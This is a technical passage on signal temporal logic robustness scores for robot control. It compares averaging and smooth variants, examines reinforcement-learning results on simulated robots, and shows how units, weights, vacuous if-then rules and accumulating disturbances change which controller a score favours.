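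### Five ways to count more of the trajectory

Several alternative scores let more samples contribute. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, replace the minimum in "always" with the mean over the n samples in its window:

(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)/n.

"And" still uses a minimum, and "or" and "eventually" still use a maximum. For "until", half the score comes from the mean of the condition that must hold beforehand and half from the event that ends the wait. Means are linear, so they are easier to optimize. In a simplified version, the designer also fixes the instant at which each "eventually" must come true. The problem then becomes a convex quadratic program for linear systems and formulas without "or". Averaging loses soundness because good samples can outweigh a violation, so Lindemann and Dimarogonas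 add constraints that restore it.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas give the example of a water tank whose level must be at least 1 during two time windows, with a limited amount of pumping. Maximizing exact robustness gave a margin of 0.215. Maximizing the average, with the added constraints, gave a margin of 0, so the water only just met the limit at its lowest sample, but the sum of the margins over all samples rose from 3.01 to 5.12. The windows contain 14 samples, and 14 × 0.215 is 3.01, so the exact method must have kept the water 0.215 above the limit at every sample. They recommend exact robustness for safety-critical systems and the average where constraints are mostly soft.

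Haghighi and colleagues change "eventually" instead. Their cumulative robustness adds up the scores of all samples at which the condition holds:

max(ρ₁, 0) + … + max(ρₙ, 0).

In an example from Haghighi and colleagues, two signals have the same ordinary robustness of 1 but cumulative scores of 2.5 and 7.5, because the higher-scoring signal reaches the required band sooner and stays there longer. The cumulative score is sound because it is positive exactly when ordinary robustness is positive. But it is zero for every violating trajectory, so it gives a gradient method almost no guidance toward satisfying the requirement. Haghighi and colleagues therefore first raise smoothed ordinary robustness until it is positive, then maximize the cumulative score, and finally reduce the control cost until the cumulative score falls to a chosen limit.

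Mehdipour and colleagues use arithmetic and geometric means, with all values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For an "and" of m parts, the score is

- ((1 + ρ₁) · … · (1 + ρₘ))^(1/m) − 1, if every part is positive
- (min(ρ₁, 0) + … + min(ρₘ, 0))/m, otherwise.

"Always" applies the same rule over time, and "or" and "eventually" use its mirror image. The score's sign agrees with that of exact robustness, but the gradient can jump where a part changes sign. As with D-GMSR, the size of the score is no longer a tolerance. For example, parts scoring 0.2 and 1 receive a combined score of 0.55.

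Varnai and Dimarogonas propose a score that stays closer to the minimum. Let m be the lowest ρᵢ, and let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m be the relative difference between ρᵢ and m. If m is positive, the score is the average of the ρᵢ with weights e^(−νdᵢ), where ν > 0 sets the sharpness. If m is negative, the score is the average of the values m·e^(dᵢ), which are always negative, with weights e^(νdᵢ). If m is zero, the score is zero. The score is sound and has the shadow-lifting property, but it is not smooth at some ties.

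Improving one part can also lower the combined score. Suppose one part stays at −1 and ν = 3. As the other part rises from −1 to −0.6, the combined score rises from −1 to −0.92. By the time the other part reaches 0 and is satisfied, the score has dropped back to −0.97. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that such a reversal is unavoidable for any score that has all the properties they list as desirable.

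Their experiment gave mixed results. They ran a learning algorithm 25 times in each setting on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two regions. When both the ordinary score and their score led to success, learning with theirs satisfied the requirement 20–25% sooner. Without built-in guidance towards the regions, however, the ordinary score led to a feasible solution in 84% of runs and theirs in 60%. The arithmetic-geometric score did so in 48%, but the paper's formula for that score differs from Mehdipour and colleagues', so the comparison may not be fair.

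Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, designed their score as a reward for learning. With n parts and δ the difference between the highest and lowest, the score of an "and" is

(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ))/n.

The error function erf rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty grows with the spread between the parts, and μ controls how quickly. The values 1, 1 and 3 score 1.26 at μ = 0.3, between their minimum of 1 and their mean of 1.67. For "or" and "eventually", the last term has a plus sign. Singh and Saha also smooth δ. Their score is smooth and lifts shadows, but it isn't sound.

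### When an average hides a violation

The next table applies these scores to four cases. The "eventually" columns use the two robots above. For "always", suppose a safe plan has a clearance margin of 0.3 at all 11 samples, and an unsafe plan has −0.2 at one sample and 1.0 at the other ten. The robots' values stay in metres, with ν = 3 and μ = 0.3. The table also includes D-GMSR, the smooth measure from Uzun and colleagues. With exponent p = 1, D-GMSR scores a violated "always" as minus the root mean square of the negative values, counting satisfied samples as zero.

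| Score | Eventually: prompt robot | Eventually: late robot | Always: safe plan | Always: unsafe plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Discrete average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Cumulative | 2.80 | 0.40 | above 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Singh and Saha | −0.54 | −4.05 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
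| D-GMSR | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.06 |

The discrete average and Singh and Saha's score both give the unsafe plan a positive value and rank it above the safe plan, so an optimizer without further constraints would choose the plan that collides. In the "eventually" columns, both robots satisfy the requirement, but Singh and Saha's score gives them negative values, although it ranks the prompt robot higher.

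Shadow-lifting, which makes a score rise when any one of several tied values rises, doesn't necessarily reduce the freedom described earlier. Varnai and Dimarogonas's score is the same for the prompt robot and the late one, because the samples outside the zone are too far from the best one to affect it.

The scores that reward longer stays did better when researchers added noise. Mehdipour and colleagues disturbed the control inputs in a task that required visits to two regions. The plan that maximized smoothed ordinary robustness failed in 58% of simulations, and the plan that maximized their own score failed in 41%. Haghighi and colleagues added noise to the system with two bands and estimated that it satisfied the formula with probability 10.5% when they maximized ordinary robustness and 44.9% when they maximized the cumulative score. Both tasks consist of "eventually" requirements, so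 if noise pushes one sample out of the target region, another can still satisfy the requirement. These results don't carry over to "always" requirements, because extra clearance at one moment cannot make up for a collision at another.

### Long horizons dilute the violation

Another weakness of averaging scores is that a brief violation counts for less as the number of samples grows. In the unsafe plan, the arithmetic-geometric score gives the one bad sample a weight of 1/11. Over 1,000 samples, that weight would be 1/1,000. For D-GMSR at p = 1, the same change reduces the weight from 0.30 to 0.03. The total gradient for correcting a short violation can therefore become very small. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) presents spreading the gradient over all samples as an advantage because the worst violations still receive the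 most emphasis, but that emphasis is only relative to the other samples.

Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, address this with a smooth minimum that ignores samples far from the worst one. Each entry aᵢ has the weight

max(θ − aᵢ, 0)/γ,

where γ sets the amount of smoothing and the threshold θ makes the weights add up to 1. Entries above θ have exactly zero weight. If k violating samples lie Δ below all the others, their combined weight is at least the smaller of 1 and kΔ/γ, however many other samples there are.

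The shifted log-sum-exp, which is also sound, has no such lower limit. Suppose both methods can understate the minimum by up to 0.2, and one sample lies 0.1 below the rest. With 10 other samples, the worst one gets a weight of 0.25 under log-sum-exp and 0.32 under the new method. With 1,000 others, the weights are 0.03 and 0.25. In a simulated task with a robot arm working beside a person, Damera and colleagues lengthened the horizon from 10 to 80 seconds. The log-sum-exp weight on the violating samples fell from 0.22 to 0.04, while the new method's weight stayed at 1.

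Unlike averaging, this approach deliberately shares the gradient among only the worst samples. This helps an optimizer repair a violation but provides no gradient for improving the rest of the trajectory.

### Six simulated robots

Singh and Saha tested how these choices affect learned controllers. They used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to predict future reward. The reward at each step was the robustness of the most recent stretch of movement. They trained controllers for six standard simulated robots with five scores: their own, classical robustness, the arithmetic-geometric mean, log-sum-exp, and Varnai and Dimarogonas's score. They tested each controller with 100 random seeds.

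Every formula asked for forward speed at some moment in a short window. Five of them also set safety limits on height or joint angles. For the Walker, a two-legged robot, the formula was

eventually[0,15] (v > 0.5) and always[0,20] (0.8 < z < 2 and |a| < 1),

where v is forward speed, z height and a an angle, and the windows count time steps. For the Swimmer, a chain of three segments, the speed threshold was 0.1 and the safety limits applied to three angles. The Half-Cheetah had no safety condition. The robots' actual goal was to move forward as fast as possible, so Singh and Saha also measured the distance covered. The table gives the averages in metres.

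| Robot | Classical | Arithmetic-geometric | Log-sum-exp | Varnai and Dimarogonas | Singh and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 307.66 | 406.29 | 111.86 | 471.29 | 541.90 |
| Hopper | 12.08 | 12.72 | 0.02 | 13.99 | 17.25 |
| Ant | 34.97 | 40.04 | 0.32 | 38.61 | 85.03 |
| Walker | 8.56 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −4.53 | 18.71 |
| Swimmer | −1.59 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.18 |
| Humanoid | 6.66 | 18.43 | 2.25 | 7.94 | 26.79 |

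Their score led to the greatest distance every time. They also evaluated all the controllers with classical robustness. The margin below is the classical robustness averaged over time, and a run counts as safe if the robustness of the safety part of the formula stayed positive throughout.

| Robot | Margin, classical | Margin, Singh and Saha | Safe runs, classical | Safe runs, Singh and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
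| Half-Cheetah | 7.30 | 12.04 | – | – |
| Hopper | 0.68 | 0.69 | 99 | 100 |
| Ant | 0.32 | 0.30 | 99 | 100 |
| Walker | 0.71 | 0.59 | 99 | 100 |
| Swimmer | 0.37 | 0.37 | 100 | 99 |
| Humanoid | 0.28 | 0.27 | 99 | 100 |

The Swimmer is the clearest case of a high score without the intended behaviour. The controller trained with classical robustness averaged a margin of 0.37 and was safe in all 100 runs, but ended up 1.59 m behind its starting point. The controller trained with Singh and Saha's score had the same margin and travelled 7.18 m forward.

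The formula probably explains the backward movement, though Singh and Saha don't test this. It requires only a moment of forward speed in each window, so the robot can surge forward briefly and drift back the rest of the time. The average score of 0.37 fits this explanation. The score can't exceed its speed part, so the best forward speed in each window must have averaged at least 0.47 m/s.

The scores for the Ant and the Humanoid are also insensitive to distance. Their classical controllers had slightly higher margins but covered less than half the distance. The safety limits cap the score, and once the speed part exceeds the safety part, going faster does not raise it. The Walker's reported classical margin of 0.71 cannot be right for the stated formula, because a height between 0.8 and 2 is never more than 0.6 from the nearer limit, so no trajectory can score above 0.6. Singh and Saha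 also name only the Ant and the Humanoid as robots for which their score did not achieve the highest margin. If the Walker figure were right, it would be a more dramatic example, with a classical margin of 0.71 against 0.59 and less than half the distance.

For the Half-Cheetah, training on classical robustness failed to maximize it. The resulting controller reached a margin of 7.30, while the one trained on Singh and Saha's score reached 12.04 on the same classical measure. This suggests that the classical reward gave the learner too little guidance to find a better controller.

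The comparison partly favours their method. They tuned its two parameters on these robots but took the settings for log-sum-exp and Varnai and Dimarogonas's score from earlier papers. The sharpness for log-sum-exp was 1, so over a window of 21 samples the smoothing error can reach about 3, several times the safety margins. The poor results for log-sum-exp may therefore come more from smoothing than from shadowing. The 100 seeds test a finished controller, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. Elsewhere in the paper, the Half-Cheetah covers 416 m instead of 542 m with the same score and number of training steps. That is still more than the 308 m from the classical score, but less than the 471 m from Varnai and Dimarogonas's score.

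Longer training helped the Swimmer, which covered 12.69 m after two million steps and was still safe in 99 of 100 runs. The Half-Cheetah averaged 464 m after the same number of steps. The standard deviation was 206 m because at high speed its front leg sometimes hit its back leg.

### Whether a training reward has to be sound

Singh and Saha argue that a reward need not be sound, because a learner compares behaviours by how much reward they earn and does not need the value that separates success from failure. If a formula is so strict that no controller can satisfy it, the reward stays negative, but the learner may still arrive at good behaviour. They also prove a weaker property, which they call aggregate soundness. The score for their "and" is positive if all parts are positive, and negative if the parts add up to less than zero. If some parts are negative but the sum is positive, the score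 can have either sign.

The argument is right about the sign, but an unsound score can also rank behaviours in the wrong order, as it does with the safe and unsafe plans above. This hardly mattered for most of these robots, probably because a robot that falls over also stops moving forward, so safety and progress require the same behaviour. The two conflict for a delivery robot that saves time by passing close to people.

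One of Singh and Saha's own experiments also suggests that a stricter formula may change the behaviour. They trained the Hopper, a one-legged robot, with four thresholds for forward motion.

| Threshold | Distance (m) | Safe runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.91 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20.67 | 100 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0 |

Singh and Saha attribute the failures to falls caused by the high speed that the stricter formulas require. But these robots hardly moved. The standard Hopper simulation ends when the robot falls, so if every step earns a negative reward, falling at once may give the highest total reward. In that case the sign of the reward does affect what the robot learns.

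An unsound reward can still be used for training. In the main comparison, Singh and Saha's score produced controllers that were safe in at least 99 of 100 runs for all five robots with safety limits, which they established using classical robustness. That check has to use the worst moment of each run. The Hopper trained with the arithmetic-geometric mean broke its safety condition in all 100 runs, even though its average classical margin was positive, at 0.58.

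But exact robustness can't replace the other measurements. The classical Swimmer passes the safety check every time and has a good margin, yet it went backwards, which can be seen only from the distance. A designer who cares about distance has to measure it separately or write it into the formula, for example by requiring the robot to be further ahead at the end of each window than at the start.

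## How predicate functions and units change the optimal controller

The Walker's formula takes the minimum of a speed, a height and an angle. These have different units, so the choice of units affects which one sets the score. Changing the angle from radians to degrees would multiply its margin by about 57, and the angle would then rarely be the smallest of the three. The formula would accept the same movements, but the learner would receive a different reward and might learn a different gait.

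### One formula, several optima

The truth of a formula depends only on the sign of each predicate function, so two functions that are non-negative at the same states express the same condition. Robustness also depends on the functions' values, so replacing one function with the other can change which trajectory maximizes robustness.

Suppose a robot has to get past an obstacle in a fixed time and can choose how wide to swing. A choice s between 0 and 1 gives a clearance margin of s metres. A wider path is longer, so the robot has to drive faster, and its margin below the speed limit is 1 − s metres per second. The formula requires both margins to be non-negative, so every such s satisfies it. The robustness is min(s, 1 − s), which is highest at s = 0.5, where the two margins are numerically equal.

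If the designer measures clearance in centimetres, the robustness becomes min(100s, 1 − s). This is largest when 100s = 1 − s, which gives s = 1/101, so the robot passes the obstacle with about 1 cm to spare. The maximum robustness rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

| Clearance in | Speed in | Robustness | Best s |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | m/s | min(s, 1 − s) | 0.50 |
| cm | m/s | min(100s, 1 − s) | 0.01 |
| m | km/h | min(s, 3.6(1 − s)) | 0.78 |
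| cm | cm/s | min(100s, 100(1 − s)) | 0.50 |

In general, multiplying the clearance by a and the speed margin by b moves the optimum to s = b/(a + b). The two scaled margins are equal at this optimum, so the requirement with the finer unit gets the smaller physical margin. Multiplying every term by the same factor leaves the optimum unchanged, and the scale-invariance that Varnai and Dimarogonas ask for in a score covers only this case.

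Units also affect which side of an "or" the controller tries to satisfy. Suppose a robot must either be inside a charging zone or drive below a speed limit, and it is 0.5 m outside the zone and 0.8 m/s too fast. The robustness is the maximum of −0.5 and −0.8, which is the distance value, so a gradient method steers the robot towards the zone. With distance in centimetres, the values are −50 and −0.8, and the same method slows the robot down instead.

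Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that a score comparing quantities in different units has no direct physical meaning. Their logic is more expressive than STL, but they point out that it inherits this limitation from STL's standard robustness.

Changing the units of clearance does not affect the constraint ρ ≥ 0, which depends only on the sign of ρ, but it does change which values of s satisfy a positive threshold. For example, ρ ≥ 0.3 allows any s from 0.3 to 0.7 when clearance is in metres, and any s from 0.003 to 0.7 when it is in centimetres.

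### Distance and squared distance

The shape of a predicate function affects which controller is optimal, even when all the units are the same. Suppose a robot must park between 1 m and 3 m from a charging post. If d is its distance from the post, the robustness is min(d − 1, 3 − d). Robustness is highest at d = 2, where it equals 1, and the robot can drift just under 1 m either way without violating the formula.

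Programmers often use squared distances, which avoid a square root and are smooth everywhere. The requirements stay the same, since d² ≤ 9 is equivalent to d ≤ 3, and d² ≥ 1 to d ≥ 1. But the robustness becomes min(d² − 1, 9 − d²), which is highest at d² = 5, or d ≈ 2.24 m, instead of at d = 2 m. The maximum score rises from 1 to 4, while the distance to the outer limit falls from 1 m to 0.76 m.

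The score of 4 overstates the tolerated deviation because squared distance changes faster than position. The slope of squared distance is 2d, which reaches 6 at the outer limit. Dividing the score by 6 gives a safe tolerance of 0.67 m, consistent with the general deviation guarantee. If a predicate function has a slope below 1, its margin understates the tolerance.

When predicates use different units, the score is still a tolerance for each predicate in its own unit. The robot that passes the obstacle with a score of 0.99 can lose just under 0.99 cm of clearance and just under 0.99 m/s of speed margin and still satisfy the specification, so the score can't be read as a single distance in metres.

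The optimum moves only because the robot must trade one predicate off against another. If the 1 m minimum were the only requirement, d − 1 and d² − 1 would rank all positions in the same order. More generally, applying the same increasing function to all predicate values leaves the maximizer unchanged, provided that negation applies only to individual predicates and the function is applied after negation. The function preserves the order of the values, so every minimum and maximum still selects the same entry.

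### Normalization

Chalupa and colleagues suggest dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds, so that the score is computed from numbers without units. The arithmetic-geometric score from Mehdipour and colleagues includes this normalization, so it needs known bounds for every signal.

For the robot passing the obstacle, dividing the clearance by 1 m and the speed margin by 1 m/s gives an optimum of s = 0.5, whatever the original units. But the designer could just as well divide the clearance by a sensor's 5 m range and the speed margin by the robot's top speed of 2 m/s. The robustness is then min(s/5, (1 − s)/2), and the optimum is s = 5/7, or about 0.71. By choosing these ranges, the designer makes 5 m of clearance count as much as 2 m/s of speed margin, an equivalence that the formula itself doesn't specify.

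Normalizing a predicate over a wide range can also compress its values. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) examined an earlier distance-based score for whether two cars share a lane. The score's range had to cover cars far apart on a wide road, so in 1,000 randomly chosen traffic situations the normalized values stayed close to zero and spanned only 0.47 of the 2 units between −1 and 1.

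*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) proposes dividing robustness by a range that depends on the trajectory. Its example requires a car either to stay below a speed of 50 for ten seconds or to exceed 2,700 engine revolutions per minute at some time within thirty. The speed part can score at most 50 and the engine part at most 2,100. Dividing a robustness of 45 by 2,100 gives about 0.02, which makes a comfortable result look marginal. The proposed method divides by the range of whichever part sets the score, so if the speed part sets it, the result is 45/50 = 0.9.

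This makes the final score easier to read, but the raw numbers still determine which part sets it. If the engine exceeded its threshold by 100 at some moment, the engine part would set the score, and the scaled score would fall to 100/2,100, or about 0.05, even though the car had satisfied both alternatives.

Another approach passes each predicate value through tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) uses tanh to make learning less sensitive to extreme values. For signals that usually stay between −3 and 3, the conditions x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 are both almost certain to fail, but their raw scores differ by a factor of about a million.

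But tanh doesn't remove the effect of units. It applies the same increasing function to every predicate, so the robot with clearance in centimetres still chooses s = 1/101. Tanh also flattens the score far from the threshold. At −7, close to the loading robot's starting value, the slope is only about three millionths of the original, so a gradient method has almost no slope to follow.

### Weighted STL

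A designer may want some requirements to count for more than others. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) attaches positive weights to the operators of a formula. The weights change the score but not which trajectories satisfy the formula.

For an "and", the weights are first scaled to add up to 1. A part with scaled weight p and score x contributes (1 − p)x if x is positive and px if x is negative. The robustness is the smallest contribution. In the paper's example, a signal must stay above 1, with weight 4, and below 3, with weight 2, so the scaled weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the signal satisfies both requirements by 0.25, the contributions are 0.083 and 0.167. If it violates both by 0.25, they are −0.167 and −0.083. In both cases, the more important requirement, staying above 1, determines the robustness.

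For a weight to express importance, the factor multiplying a score has to change with the score's sign. Two papers on learning weights from people's preferences, *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) and *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025), use the simpler min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two parts. Here a weight acts like a change of unit. Doubling the weight of clearance gives min(2s, 1 − s) and moves the optimum from 1/2 to 1/3, so the robot keeps less clearance because the designer declared clearance more important. When the clearance requirement is violated, the same weight has the intended effect, since it makes a lack of clearance count double.

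With the 2020 formula, scaled weights of p on clearance and 1 − p on speed give min((1 − p)s, p(1 − s)), which is maximized at s = p. A weight of 2/3 on clearance therefore gives a clearance of 0.67 m. If clearance is measured in centimetres, the same weight gives 2 cm, and restoring s = 0.5 takes weights of 100 to 1. A designer has to know the units, or normalize first, to interpret a weight.

Weights are most useful when the formula leaves a choice open. For a robot that could visit either region A or region B in a symmetrical layout, Mehdipour and colleagues obtained a path through A with weights of 2 and 1, and a path through B with the weights swapped. In another example, a car can reach its goal only by crossing a blocked area or leaving its lane. Equal weights give both violations the same score, and a higher weight on the blocked area makes leaving the lane the better option.

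In return, the designer has to choose a weight for every part of each "and" and "or", and possibly for each time step under "always" and "eventually". The 2020 paper leaves a systematic way of doing this to future work. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that suitable weights vary greatly between driving scenarios, are easy to misread and often need normalization. They instead rank the requirements in strict order of priority.

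### Scoring a predicate by its likely future

Lin and colleagues replace the predicate's value with model predictive robustness, a prediction of how likely the predicate is to keep its current truth value. Distance to the lane boundary, for example, doesn't distinguish a car driving parallel to the boundary from one that is drifting across it and will soon be in another lane.

The method samples 1,000 possible trajectories for the controlled car over the next 1.5 seconds, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. At each time step, it counts the share of samples in which the predicate is still true, if it is true now, or still false, if it is false now. Let P be the average share over all the steps, and let P_min and P_max be the lowest and highest averages in the data for that truth value. The score is

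(P − P_min)/(P_max − P_min)

if the predicate is true now, and minus this quantity if it is false. The score has no units and always lies between −1 and 1.

Sampling is too slow to use while driving, so Lin and colleagues train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth function to examples, to predict the score from current measurements such as positions, speeds and distances to lane boundaries. If the prediction has the wrong sign, they set it to zero. They used highD, a dataset of recorded traffic on German motorways, with 12,500 data points for each predicate that involves other cars and 3,750 for each other predicate. The model took less than 5 ms per predicate on average. For the shared-lane predicate, the new scores spanned 1.96 of the 2 available units, and relative speed strongly influenced them.

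To test the score in a planner, Lin and colleagues combined three traffic rules: keep a safe distance, don't brake unnecessarily and obey the speed limit. They planned trajectories for 100 recorded scenarios and compared them with those of the human drivers.

| Score used in planning | Trajectories scoring above the human's | Average increase in score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier normalized score | 53.95% | 48.08% |
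| Model predictive robustness | 88.23% | 51.84% |

The difference is large, but the score in each row is the same one the planner used to choose its trajectories. The comparison doesn't show how often either planner broke a rule. In one illustrated scenario, both planners braked to restore a safe distance that the human driver had failed to keep, and the planner using the earlier score braked harder.

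With this method, the designer still has to weigh requirements against each other, though less visibly. The normalization stretches each predicate's observed range of P to the same length. For "brakes abruptly", P ranges only from 0.387 to 0.415 when the predicate is true, while for the shared-lane predicate it ranges from 0.19 to 0.99. A change of 0.03 in the first probability therefore counts as much as a change of 0.80 in the second. The result also depends on how widely the method samples the car's future speeds and positions. Lin and colleagues say that other predicates and datasets may need a carefully designed prediction model and set of measurements. The designer can also no longer tell from a score of 0.8 how many metres the car may stray.

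### Requirements of the form "if A then B"

Many requirements apply only under a condition, such as "if a request arrives, grant it within two seconds". In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is

max(−ρ(A), ρ(B)).

A trajectory on which A never happens satisfies the formula regardless of B, which is called vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition to Beatty and Bryant in 1994, who called it antecedent failure. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies the idea to STL and notes that a signal that never meets the condition is useless as a test.

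The maximum can also mislead when A does happen. Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), consider a system in which a request or a grant counts only when its signal reaches 4. The formula is

always (if req ≥ 4, then eventually[0,2] gnt ≥ 4).

In their example, the requests peak at 5, and after one of them the grant signal reaches only 1. The robustness is −1, the larger of 4 − 5 = −1 for "not A" and −3 for the grant. An engineer would expect −3, since the grant falls 3 short. The score measures how much weaker the requests would have to be for the formula to stop applying, not how badly the system responded.

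For a tester, this is a misleading number. A controller that can influence A can exploit it. Let a(t) and b(t) be the robustness of A and B at time t. The robustness of "always, if A then B" is

min over t of max(−a(t), b(t)).

If the controller can keep a(t) at or below −m throughout, with m > 0, every term in the minimum is at least m, and so is the score. If A happens at some time t, then −a(t) is zero or less, and a positive score can't exceed b(t). Preventing A therefore gives a higher score than responding to it whenever m is larger than the largest b(t) the controller can achieve when A happens.

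Suppose a delivery robot must obey the rule "whenever you carry at least 1 kg, be within 1 m of the depot at some time in the next 10 seconds". A robot that never picks anything up has a(t) = −1 throughout and scores 1. A robot that collects a 5 kg parcel and gets no closer than 0.4 m to the depot scores at most 0.6. Even a perfect delivery can't score more than 1, so staying idle is optimal, and it uses less energy. If the designer measures the load in grams, the idle robot scores 1,000, while a delivery still scores at most 1.

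The search can also move towards this solution from a plan that carries a parcel. Suppose the robot carries 1.5 kg and comes no closer than 4 m to the depot. "Not A" scores −0.5 and B scores −3, so the gradient depends only on the load. Making the parcel slightly lighter raises the overall score, but moving slightly closer to the depot doesn't change it.

The same kind of solution occurs in reactive synthesis, which builds controllers from yes-or-no formulas without robustness scores. The usual goal there is "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees". *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that violate the assumptions. Its method excludes strategies that win by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions.

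In STL, the designer of the delivery robot can add "eventually carry at least 1 kg" to the formula, which lowers the idle robot's score to −1. But a single pick-up satisfies this addition, however many deliveries the designer wanted. Requiring the condition to occur would also make no sense for a rule such as "if the battery overheats, stop", because the designer would prefer that the battery never overheat.

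### Separating inputs from outputs

Ferrère and colleagues' remedy is to declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs, and to compute two scores instead of one.

- Output robustness treats the inputs as fixed. A predicate with no output signal in it scores +∞ if it is true and −∞ if it is false. All other predicates keep their usual values.
- Input vacuity measures only the inputs. A predicate that involves any other signal scores 0.

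The minimums and maximums stay the same. In the request-and-grant example, "not A" now scores −∞ during each request, so B determines the score and the output robustness is −3, as the engineer expected. If no request reaches 4, the output robustness is +∞, which marks the result as vacuous. The input vacuity is then how much the requests could grow before a response was required, which is 2 for requests that peak at 2.

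Ferrère and colleagues tried this on a model of an engine's air and fuel supply. The formula required the air-to-fuel ratio to stay within 1% of 14.7 for two seconds after a sudden push of the accelerator pedal by more than 10 degrees. In one run the pedal moved only 9.95 degrees, so the limit on the ratio did not apply. Ordinary robustness was still 0.08, the distance between the highest ratio and its limit. Output robustness was +∞, and input vacuity was 0.05.

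They then minimized each score to search for pedal movements that violate the requirement. With the angle in degrees, both scores led to the same violation. When they measured the angle in revolutions, the 10-degree threshold became 0.028, and ordinary robustness stayed at 0.028 for all 100 iterations. That value came from moments when the pedal was at rest, so changing the size of the push did not change the score. With output robustness, the search found a violation after 88 iterations.

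A second test used an industrial model of a hydrogen fuel cell, with a yes-or-no input as the condition. In the parameter study, ordinary robustness was 0.5 for every satisfying run and −0.5 for every violating one, while output robustness varied with the quality of the response. A separate search for a violation found none with either score.

Giving the input predicates infinite values removes their units from the comparison, which still mixes outputs measured in different units. Ferrère and colleagues describe units as a separate problem. Their vacuity measure also differs from the usual one when the condition A itself depends on an output, as in "if the output rises above zero, it must stay below 5 for two seconds".

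The method doesn't stop a controller from preventing A either. Its output robustness takes the inputs as given, which suits a tester who chooses them. If the designer of the delivery robot declares the load an input and maximizes output robustness, the idle robot scores +∞, and no delivery can score as high. If the load is declared an output, both predicates keep their ordinary values, and the idle robot scores 1 again. Output robustness is more useful here as a check on the finished controller, with the load declared an input. A value of +∞ then means that the robot never carried a parcel heavy enough for the delivery rule to apply.

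## Margins used up by disturbances and model error

Even when the formula applies and its units are well chosen, the robustness score describes the planned trajectory, which a real robot never follows exactly. Wind may push the robot sideways, its wheels may slip, or it may be heavier than modeled. Whether the margin covers the resulting deviation depends on the robot's dynamics and feedback controller.

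### From a disturbance to a deviation

The margin bounds how far the trajectory can deviate from the plan without violating the formula. It doesn't directly bound the disturbances that cause the deviation, because the size of the deviation also depends on the system's dynamics, how long the disturbance acts, and whether anything corrects it. Das and colleagues therefore define a separate quantity, resilience, as the largest disturbance bound for which every possible trajectory from a given starting state still satisfies the formula.

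A wrong model parameter also causes a deviation, whose size depends on the plan. If the robot's wheels are 2% smaller than the model assumes, it ends up 2 cm short on a planned 1 m drive and 16 cm short on a planned 8 m drive.

Suppose the real trajectory is never more than a distance e from the planned one. By the deviation guarantee, it satisfies the formula if L·e is less than the planned trajectory's margin, where L again limits how fast the predicate functions change with the state (L = 1 for signed distances). Yuan and Liu (2025), in *Continuous-Time Control Synthesis for Multiple Quadrotors under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, plan flights under this condition. *Co-design of Control and Planning for Multi-rotor UAVs with Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) develops the planner and the tracking controller together so that the worst tracking error stays below the planned robustness.

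A robot can break this condition and still satisfy the formula, because a large deviation may lead away from the obstacle or occur at a time that doesn't affect whether the formula holds.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a plan has a margin of 0.3 m and lasts ten steps of one second, and each step adds up to 0.05 m of new error. Let eₖ be the bound on the total error after k steps, starting from e₀ = 0. If the dynamics multiply the old error by a at each step, then

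eₖ₊₁ = a·eₖ + 0.05.

A robot that drives open loop, without correcting its position, keeps all its old error, so a = 1. Feedback that halves the error at each step gives a = 0.5. In an unstable system, such as a robot reversing with a trailer, errors grow even without new disturbances, so a is greater than 1. The last row of the table uses a = 1.5.

| Error bound (m) after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
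|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| With feedback | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unstable | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.61 | 5.67 |

In open loop, the bound reaches the margin at the sixth step and exceeds it at the seventh. With feedback, the bound approaches 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1 m but never exceeds that value, so a longer plan needs no extra margin. In the unstable case, the bound exceeds the margin at the fourth step.

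The same calculation shows how much new error per step the 0.3 m margin can absorb. For new errors of at most w and a ≠ 1, the bound is

eₖ = w(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a).

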